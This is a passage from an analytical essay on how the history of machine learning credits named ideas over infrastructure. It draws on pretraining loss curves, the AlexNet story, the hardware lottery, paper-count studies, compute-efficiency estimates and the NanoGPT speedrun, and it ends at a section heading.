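where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the correct token at position *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

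OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic followed on December 4. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data, and published Anthropic's loss curve in response. According to 机器之心, the curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released.

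These curves show how quickly pretraining improved, but not why. OpenAI's graph plots loss against date, so a drop could come from more compute, a better algorithm, cleaner data or less wasted time on the cluster. Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency" and asked for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. McCandlish's upper limit is too loose to show the training compute for Anthropic's models, since many of them used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心.

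The curves also omit everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the graph that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, people who credited OpenAI's progress in those years to bigger pretraining runs were wrong, and they could not check until OpenAI published the numbers.

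Readers also can't use the curves to compare the two companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. GPT-4o also divides text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

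Raschka expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. On a graph like OpenAI's, that work would lower the loss just as a new algorithm would, and nobody outside the company could tell which had caused the improvement.

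## How histories of machine learning select their milestones

Historians of machine learning must choose a few dozen events from millions of papers. They tend to start with work already prominent for its citations, a prize or a record score, then connect these milestones into a story of one idea leading to the next. If the published record favors named methods, a history written this way will too. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), for example, has more than 555 references and is organized mostly by idea, with one section on hardware.

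Record scores on benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compete to make the most accurate predictions, are especially convenient milestones. Each comes with a date, a number and usually the name of a method, which is most of the information in a timeline entry. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the importance of these scores to the late 1980s, when funders had lost patience with rival camps of AI researchers who could not agree on what counted as progress. The US government pushed the field towards benchmarks.

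According to *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of topics in the machine learning literature, a method usually becomes popular after it beats earlier ones on a benchmark by a large margin. When a historian finds that a method set a record and then collected thousands of citations, the citations may therefore be a result of the record rather than separate evidence of the method's importance.

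### AlexNet and its graphics code

Histories of machine learning usually begin the modern period in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that identifies objects in photographs. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as the vision model that "kicked off the era of deep learning". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on 1.3 million labeled images from the ImageNet collection. On the test images, its five best guesses missed the correct label 18.9% of the time, considerably less often than those of any earlier system.

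Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, gives a fuller account for the Computer History Museum. Krizhevsky was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs and had already written cuda-convnet, a program that trained image networks on a single Nvidia card. Sutskever persuaded him to try it on ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to several GPUs, ran it on a two-card computer in a bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize".

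AlexNet's program relied on CUDA, the system Nvidia released in 2007 for running general calculations on its graphics chips. The training images came from ImageNet, a project Fei-Fei Li started in 2006, and her team paid online workers to label them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, mentions "a very efficient GPU implementation" in its abstract. Short histories leave out this engineering when their writers reduce the paper to the name AlexNet.

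In 2011, the year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained a similar type of network, DanNet, on GPUs and won four image recognition contests. Hsu explains that those contests used smaller datasets and did not change computer vision researchers' minds. AlexNet became the milestone partly because ImageNet, a huge data infrastructure project, was a more convincing test.

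### Rebuilding a network from 1989

An experiment left Andrej Karpathy inclined to credit chip engineers for AlexNet. In 2022, he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 tiny images. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop without using its GPU.

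Karpathy then updated the network with techniques from 33 years of research, including a different loss function, the AdamW optimizer, training on slightly shifted copies of the images, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Separately, Karpathy tried a training set about seven times as large. The original images seem to be lost, so the new versions used similar ones from a later collection.

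| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 original | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| With modern methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| With more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| With both | 50,000 | 24 |

Together, the methods and the data removed 58 errors. The methods removed 50 if added first and 30 if added after the data. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, credits the methods with removing 40 errors and the data with removing 18. By this measure, ideas contributed about twice as much as data, which looks like evidence against Karpathy's conclusion.

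However, the experiment kept the network at its 1989 size, and AlexNet was about 6,000 times as large. Karpathy argued that the gains were running out, and that someone sent back to 1989 would soon need a bigger computer to go further. Some later ideas, such as the shortcuts between layers in ResNet, mainly help networks that nobody could have trained in 1989. Faster computers also let researchers find ideas faster. A dozen training runs would have taken 36 days in 1989 and about 18 minutes on the laptop.

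Karpathy thought LeCun would have recognized AlexNet's design and training method immediately. His list of people who deserve credit for the 2012 result therefore includes those who increased hard drive capacity, wrote CUDA, and built the image search and labeling services behind ImageNet. He credited AlexNet's three inventors with the "final assembly". Most of the others were not trying to advance AI, so a history of AI can reasonably give them less space, but an explanation of why the advance came in 2012 and not in 1995 should still include them.

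### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) makes this argument more generally. By 1963, researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters, and by 1989 they had combined it with image networks like LeCun's. Yet deep networks became widely accepted only decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which fetch data through a narrow channel and are badly suited to multiplying large grids of numbers. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

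Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A history that lists only the winners tends to present their success as proof of merit.

Capsule networks, a 2017 design, may have lost out. Their inventors wanted them to handle rotated objects better than existing networks did. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, describes how hard capsule networks are to run. Toolkits such as PyTorch get their speed from a small set of operations that engineers have tuned by hand for each chip. Capsule networks need other operations. The easiest and fastest way to run them was to imitate the missing operations with the tuned ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

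Barham and Isard also tried software that writes chip code automatically. On a common operation that engineers had already tuned, its code could still be eight times slower than theirs after an hour of searching. For capsules, however, one such program found code that beat a hand-written version after about 17 minutes, according to a summary of the paper on Adrian Colyer's blog, also titled *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019). That search covered only one operation, and a whole network may need many.

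This is good evidence that unusual ideas are harder to test. It doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware that suited them better, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out which ideas would have succeeded on different machines.

### How much the transformer owes to parallel hardware

The transformer is an obvious candidate for a winner of the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. A recurrent network reads a 1,000-token text in 1,000 consecutive steps. During training, a transformer can process all 1,000 positions in a layer at once because the whole text is already available. It has to compare up to a million pairs of tokens, but a GPU can make those comparisons in parallel.

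The time needed to train a network can be written as

*T* = *C* / (*uP*)

where *C* is the training compute needed to reach a given loss, *P* is the chips' peak speed and *u* is utilization. Suppose a recurrent network needs twice as much compute as a transformer and runs at 10% utilization instead of 40%. The transformer then finishes eight times as fast. It gains a factor of two by needing less arithmetic and a factor of four by suiting the hardware.

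Hardware can't explain all of the transformer's success, because Gundlach and colleagues found a large advantage over recurrent networks even when they counted only arithmetic. But counting arithmetic leaves out how fast the hardware performs it, so it doesn't measure the transformer's full advantage to a laboratory with a fixed budget and a deadline.

"Lottery" is also slightly misleading here. The transformer's designers deliberately made it suit parallel hardware, so the fit was part of the idea. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, points out that researchers can also steer hardware design by writing software for features that chip makers don't yet offer widely.

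The lottery argument is stronger for the years after 2017. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives, such as models that generate text by diffusion. A new design has to compete with years of engineering on transformers, including FlashAttention, and if it loses, a historian may record only that the transformer was the better idea.

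### Which models count as notable

A database can make the choice of milestones more consistent, though it still needs rules for what to include. Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a widely used one of 3,731 machine learning models. A model can enter only if it has a learning component, somebody actually trained it, and reliable documents show that it existed. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

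- It has over 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has over a million monthly users.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually according to a recognized benchmark.
- It had equivalent historical significance, or Epoch's staff judge it at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria.

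The citation threshold used to be lower. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set it at 1,000, and Epoch's main page for the database still gives that figure. A model with 2,000 citations counts as highly cited on one page but not on another, so comparing studies that use the list requires knowing which version each study used.

Epoch AI includes an early learning machine, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, although it has no paper of its own, but excludes a historically significant theoretical work on the same subject because nobody trained a model for it. The cost criterion also admits expensive models that few people have cited, so these rules don't simply favor theory or famous papers.

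A database that accepts only trained models can't include CUDA, PyTorch, ImageNet or Meta's clusters. It can't include the Adam optimizer either, so the rule leaves out some named ideas along with the infrastructure. The transformer can be represented because "Attention Is All You Need" presented trained models in 2017, but a communication library has no entry even if it helped train a hundred models.

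The entries also contain less data on infrastructure. Epoch AI has citation counts for 1,484 of the models and training compute for 1,429, but the number of chips for 860 and the usual measure of utilization for only 63. This mostly reflects what developers disclose. Database users can easily plot citations or compute over time, but a graph of utilization would have to rely on fewer than 2% of the models.

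Epoch says that its database's coverage before 2010 is sparse and concentrates on models mentioned in textbooks and reviews. Discussion in the same kinds of sources can also count as evidence of a model's historical significance. This is a sensible way to find old models, but the database can't then be used to check independently whether textbooks feature the right ones. That limitation matters much less for studying trends in training compute, the purpose for which Epoch's founders created the database.

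### Two studies that count papers

Counting papers avoids picking individual milestones. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. They used software to extract topics from titles and authors' keywords, merged different terms for the same topic, and counted each topic's papers by year.

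Some topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning instead grew steadily, from 138 in 2017 to 1,202.

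The conferences grew from 2,445 papers to 19,800 over the same period, so the counts are easier to interpret as shares. Reinforcement learning rose only from 5.6% to 6.1% of all papers, so nearly all of its growth came from the growth of the field. Language models grew much faster than the field, from less than 4% of papers in 2022 to almost 19% in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether they could have predicted the surges. They set four criteria using data up to 2021, including fast recent growth and a presence at three or more of the conferences. They applied these criteria to 223 topics in 2022 and counted a topic as having exploded if its papers at least tripled by 2025. The criteria flagged 71 topics, of which 19 (27%) exploded, compared with 13.5% of all the topics. They missed 11 other topics that exploded. Since the total number of papers grew by a factor of about 2.3 in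 those three years, a topic could meet the threshold by increasing its share of the field by only about a third.

Lu and colleagues used a much larger collection, about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally the papers of each year were spread over them. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, whose standard formula is

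*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

where *x*ᵢ is how often keyword *i* appears, *n* is the number of keywords and *x̄* is their average frequency. The result is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a single keyword takes nearly everything.

The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, the year of the transformer paper, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%, while the share of systems research shrank. Of nearly 919,000 moves researchers made between fields, 54% were into AI. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas the next one would come from.

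The study gives better evidence for the concentration of attention than for its causes. Keyword inequality did not change after AlexNet, so the evidence for the main pattern comes from one breakthrough. Lu and colleagues also chose AlexNet, the transformer and large language models as their three breakthroughs before they began, and fitted separate curves to the periods between them. Their results therefore can't show whether a historian would be right to choose those three.

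Another part of the analysis counted a noun in the abstracts as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. By this measure, the number of active ideas rose after each breakthrough and then fell below its expected ceiling. The fall could mean that researchers were running out of ideas or that they were settling on standard terms. The definition also excludes improvements that have no name. A fix to a computing cluster would count only if engineers coined a word for it and that word met the same threshold.

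Infrastructure is even harder to see in the conference study because its five conferences don't include NSDI, SOSP or ISCA, where companies have published some of their most detailed papers on training systems.

### Why a surge in papers is not a surge in capability

Paper counts measure what researchers choose to write about, and that can change suddenly while the technology improves gradually. Suppose language models answer 50% of a set of questions correctly and improve by five percentage points a year. If researchers find the models useful only above 80%, they will write almost nothing about them for six years and then a great deal. A graph of papers would show a sharp rise in the seventh year, although the models improved no more that year than in any other.

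Paper counts can also misdate an advance. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, but papers on language models remained below 340 a year at the five conferences until 2022. Someone who dated the advance by the surge in papers would place it around 2023, by which time OpenAI had finished GPT-4. Paper counts would also miss much of what reinforcement learning did for OpenAI's reasoning models, because reinforcement learning's share of papers hardly changed.

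Publication counts are even more misleading for hardware. Hooker reports that machine learning publications grew exponentially over about 30 years while hardware publications stayed fairly even, partly because chip companies guard their intellectual property. Computing power increased enormously in that period, so a history based on paper counts would understate progress in hardware.

*Topic Space Trajectories* found that topics usually grow quickly after a large benchmark gain. If that pattern holds, a sudden surge in a topic is evidence that some result impressed people. The surge doesn't show whether that result came from a new method, better tuning or a bigger cluster, and it is a poor measure of how large the improvement was.

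### What cost records showed in rayon and oil

Records from some older industries allow a more direct check on how much famous inventions mattered. In a 1965 book, the economist Samuel Hollander examined how DuPont cut the cost of making rayon, an artificial fiber. In most of the plants, minor technical changes accounted for more than half of the savings from new technology. John Enos found a similar pattern in oil refining, where companies saved more by improving a new process than by introducing it.

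In a made-up example, a new process cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $80, and small improvements then reduce it by 5% a year. After ten years it costs about $48. The improvements have saved $32, or 62% of the total savings, although none of them saved more than $4. A history of inventions would probably describe only the new process.

Robin Hanson has used research on innovation in other fields to argue that AI will also advance in many small steps. The comparison with rayon and oil supports the view that histories neglect engineering, but it may fail, partly because progress in AI is harder to measure by cost. A pound of rayon is much the same from year to year, so its cost is a fair measure of progress. The best AI models can do things that no earlier model could do at any price, so there is no earlier cost to compare.

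Minor changes in a factory differ from infrastructure work and are probably closer to PPO's code changes. The small savings in a refinery depended on the process that engineers were improving. A defender of famous inventions could reasonably give the original process part of the credit for everything that followed, just as a defender of infrastructure could give CUDA part of the credit for every later network.

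AI might also be less mature, and in a young field, large inventions may arrive often enough to outweigh the improvements between them. Nobody can check this with Hollander's method, because AI companies don't publish how much of their savings came from new designs, better code or cheaper chips.

### Histories that do include the engineering

Good historians use interviews and memoirs as well as papers, and their work is the best reply to the complaint that histories credit ideas over infrastructure. Hsu got Hinton's summary directly from him, checked details with Krizhevsky, and drew on Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, and a book by the journalist Cade Metz. The resulting account is short but gives graphics chips, software and labeled data as much weight as neural networks. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed researchers, officials and executives, go further and conclude that deep learning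 took over the field because it benefited from large datasets and faster computers, "not because of any major intellectual advancement". Altman's recollection of the work behind GPT-4 is another example.

Histories do not simply reproduce what researchers published. That complaint is more plausible about short accounts, such as the opening paragraphs of papers and the timelines in presentations, which far more people read. Those accounts have room for a name and a date, such as "AlexNet, 2012."

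Even the better histories tend to credit infrastructure through a famous person or product. For CUDA, Hsu names Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but none of the engineers who wrote it. The people who labeled ImageNet appear as "gig workers". Krizhevsky gets individual credit for writing fast code, but he was also the paper's first author, and the network is named after him.

AlexNet was unusually easy to document, too. One person wrote most of the important code, ran it at home, and was available to answer questions. Even so, the museum spent five years negotiating with Google before it could release the original program. Many of the versions already online were re-creations other people had written from the paper.

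## Measuring what drove progress without counting citations

Citations, prizes and timelines all depend on what people chose to write down or remember. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach the same performance, then estimating how much progress came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. But infrastructure work is hard to find in these estimates too, because analysts divide progress into those two categories.

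### Dividing progress between compute and efficiency

Analysts usually start with training compute and then ask how much further better methods made it go. They measure this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new design needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss that the old one reaches with 3 × 10²² FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Multiplying the two parts gives

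effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

which is how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model.

Gains in compute and efficiency multiply together, so analysts compare their logarithms, which counts a tenfold gain in either one equally. A statistical study of hundreds of language models, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Efficiency therefore contributed about 4.3 factors of ten and compute about seven, so efficiency accounts for about 38% of the combined gain on this logarithmic scale.

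Ho's team inferred the 22,000-fold gain from the improvement that remained after they accounted for growth in compute. The figure therefore includes anything else that made models better, such as cleaner data or more careful tuning, along with any errors in the estimates.

### Where infrastructure work goes

The formula for training compute is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is each chip's peak speed, *u* is utilization and *t* is training time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 30 days. At 20% utilization, it gets about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its engineers raise utilization to 40%, it gets about 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the same machines. An analyst would record this as a doubling of compute, just as if the company had bought another 10,000 chips, and would see no gain in efficiency at all.

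Other infrastructure work enters the formula in the same way. Faster recovery from failures increases the productive part of *t*, and better communication software lets a company use a larger *N*.

Engineering can matter a lot even when utilization stays the same. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The extra communication cuts utilization to 40%, and the company's engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company tripled its chips, its compute would have doubled without the engineers' work and tripled with it, so their work increased compute by a factor of 1.5. Outsiders would see only that compute had grown and utilization hadn't changed. Utilization in well-documented training runs has stayed within a factor of about two since 2019, and one reader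 of the essay gave the same explanation, that engineers were mostly making up for the extra communication in larger clusters.

The company might instead count the repair as a gain in efficiency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that such gains amounted to about 4× a year, including gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes suspects this counts some work twice, once as an efficiency gain and again as part of the growth in compute. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models and feels odd correcting Amodei, who has a great deal.

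Outsiders can also mistake better infrastructure for algorithmic progress. When a company doesn't disclose its training compute, they may estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed utilization. If they assume 30% and the true figure is 45%, their estimate of compute is too low by a factor of 1.5. The model then looks 1.5 times as compute-efficient as it is, and they may credit a better algorithm for a gain that came from running the cluster well.

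### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations on a small transformer, varying the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and three parts of the network's design one at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

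The changes also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gave a predicted 21.7× efficiency gain for a modern transformer over an LSTM, the older recurrent design, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76×, still 290 times too small.

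They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found a likely explanation, which is that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove, they found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. An efficiency gain that grows with training compute is called a scale-dependent gain. In contrast, the changes to the transformer since 2017 gave roughly the same advantage at every size tested.

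The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended using extra compute mostly to enlarge the model. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Following the older rule does little harm in a small training run but wastes more and more compute as runs get bigger.

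Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, with these results:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88% of the log gain. This is good evidence for the histories that feature named ideas, since the most famous idea ranks far ahead of the rest. Chinchilla also has a name and a paper, although it corrected a mistake more than it introduced a method. Byrnes points out that finding the mistake required many very large training jobs, so the discovery depended on infrastructure.

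The main weakness is that the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. All the results for 2023 scale are extrapolated, across about five tenfold increases in compute for the LSTMs, and small errors grow quickly over that range. For example, if the transformer's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase, it grows 32-fold over five of them, but if it grows by a factor of 2.5 each time, it grows 98-fold.

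Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done very little work on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned learning rates for both and based their LSTM on the practice of Melis and colleagues, who had earlier shown how much a neglected baseline could improve. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following the older rule, but for many models nobody outside knows what they did.

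The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, nearly a fifth of the gain on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenization, errors in their extrapolation or a long tail of small innovations. If small innovations explain it, many of them may be the sort of work that histories leave out.

The gains in the table don't include systems work. Gundlach and colleagues state that their measure leaves out FlashAttention and software for spreading a model over many GPUs, because neither reduces the amount of arithmetic. Their 88% is therefore a share of the gain in arithmetic efficiency, not of all progress in AI.

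### When credit has no fixed shares

Scale-dependent gains also make it harder to say how much credit an idea deserves for progress. Suppose a model's performance is 1 with neither a new idea nor new infrastructure, 2 with either one alone, and 10 with both. Removing either one then loses 8 of the 9 points gained, so each seems responsible for 89% of the gain. But adding either one first gains only 1 point.

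No experiment can settle how to divide the other 7, because it appears only when the idea and the infrastructure are both present. The Shapley value would give each 4.5. That is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't show which one did more.

Taking logarithms removes this difficulty if an idea multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. With a constant gain of 5× and a thousandfold increase in compute, the idea accounts for 19% of the log gain whichever comes first. If the idea's gain instead grows from 5× to 50× over the same increase in compute, the idea and the added compute together raise effective compute 50,000-fold. The idea then accounts for 15% of the log gain if it comes first and 36% if it comes second.

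The transformer seems to be an idea of this sort. If the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of its 352-fold gain would never have appeared without the chips and software that let companies train bigger models, and the same chips would have produced much less progress with LSTMs. A historian can say that both were necessary, but crediting the transformer with 72% of the gain assumes 2023 levels of compute.

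An estimate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer who keeps training larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method further. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at 2× when compared with ordinary transformers, which means no progress.

Measuring progress over shorter periods reduces the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3×. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5×. The two gains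 differ only modestly because compute grew just threefold between the models, whereas the 22,000× estimate covers a period in which compute grew by a factor of millions.

The same difficulty arises in a recent argument about AI's contribution to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration over the past year. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time. Counting that expansion separately cuts AI's share to below 50%. However, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers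 faster, AI could reasonably get part of the credit for that too.

### A race to train a small model

If engineering had made training much faster without reducing the arithmetic, training times should have fallen much faster than FLOP counts. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, looked for such a difference in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition begun in 2024 to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. In the main contest, the model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and everyone uses the same data. The organizers keep the code, training curve and time for every record.

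Gundlach used AI models to estimate the training FLOP behind each record and compared them with the record times. Nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the GPUs busier or using less precise arithmetic, contributed about 1.1× from 2024 to 2026. This is the best direct evidence against a large hidden contribution from infrastructure.

One reason for the small figure is that the competition started from code that was already fast and included FlashAttention. To look further back, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, up to about $50,000, with the $672 that Andrej Karpathy spent to reproduce it in 2024. Hardware had become about 11 times as cheap for the same peak speed, and Karpathy's version needed about a third as many operations. That leaves

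50,000 / (11 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.25

as the possible contribution of better software and higher utilization. The figure is very rough. OpenAI didn't report how many times it had passed its data through GPT-2, and Gundlach thinks the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four. The true contribution could therefore be negligible or fairly large.

Byrnes made a similar guess for a longer period. In 2026, Karpathy's nanochat program matched GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 1/600 of what the original cost. Byrnes suggested the following breakdown. The last column converts it into shares of the log gain.

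| Source of savings | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Faster software and other optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Byrnes chose these numbers to see whether a plausible set could multiply to 600, so they aren't measurements. They also aren't independent of Gundlach's calculation, since both rely on Karpathy's estimate of what GPT-2 cost. Still, in both calculations, software accounts for less than a hundredfold reduction in cost.

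Optimization can't keep multiplying training speed year after year on the same hardware, as new algorithms might, because utilization can't exceed 100%. A company that already achieves 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5. Byrnes thinks optimization might make training 20 times as fast if the original code was hasty enough, and perhaps 3 times as fast if engineers had already spent months on it.

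This argument limits what better software can save on a given cluster, but not how large a cluster it can make usable. Gundlach makes the same distinction, describing much systems work as "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because many large models would be impractical to train without it. The speedrun can't measure that benefit. Its eight GPUs fit in one machine, so competitors never have to connect buildings full of GPUs or keep a job running through hundreds of failures. Even if engineering added 1.1× in this contest, it could still have been indispensable to GPT-4.

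### Better data

Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown. In the blog post "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress", Beren Millidge argues that progress should be divided into compute, algorithms and data, and that analysts have been counting most of the progress from data as algorithmic. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions.

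Companies behave as if data matters. Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and commission copies of popular websites where models can practice tasks.

If Millidge is right, infrastructure deserves much more credit than the speedrun suggests, because building data pipelines is infrastructure work. In Byrnes's breakdown, data and software optimizations together make up 47% of the log gain, nearly twice as much as learning algorithms. Not all data work is clearly infrastructure, since a new way of filtering or generating data can be a named idea, and paying a doctor to write questions isn't really engineering. But analysts who call all of this "algorithmic progress"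 encourage readers to imagine new network designs.

Millidge admits to offering experience instead of detailed evidence, but proposes a good test. Researchers could train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, using each recipe once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute in all four runs. The results would show how much of the improvement came from the recipe, the data and the combination of the two. Millidge strongly expects the data to matter most.

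The published comparisons suggest a smaller effect, at least for general web text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three in efficiency, though the study claimed 10× for its own new dataset. In the speedrun post, Gundlach estimates that better data quality gave a 2–4× improvement between GPT-2 and its modern copies. Much of the remaining improvement came from using data sensibly, for instance by training once on more text instead of repeatedly on the same text.

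The importance of data also depends on how researchers measure performance. Ho's 2024 study measured how well models predicted text, and Byrnes doubts that training on exam questions helps much with that. Better data therefore can't easily explain the 22,000× estimate. It explains rising scores on mathematics and programming tests much better.

### Estimates that differ by a factor of 20

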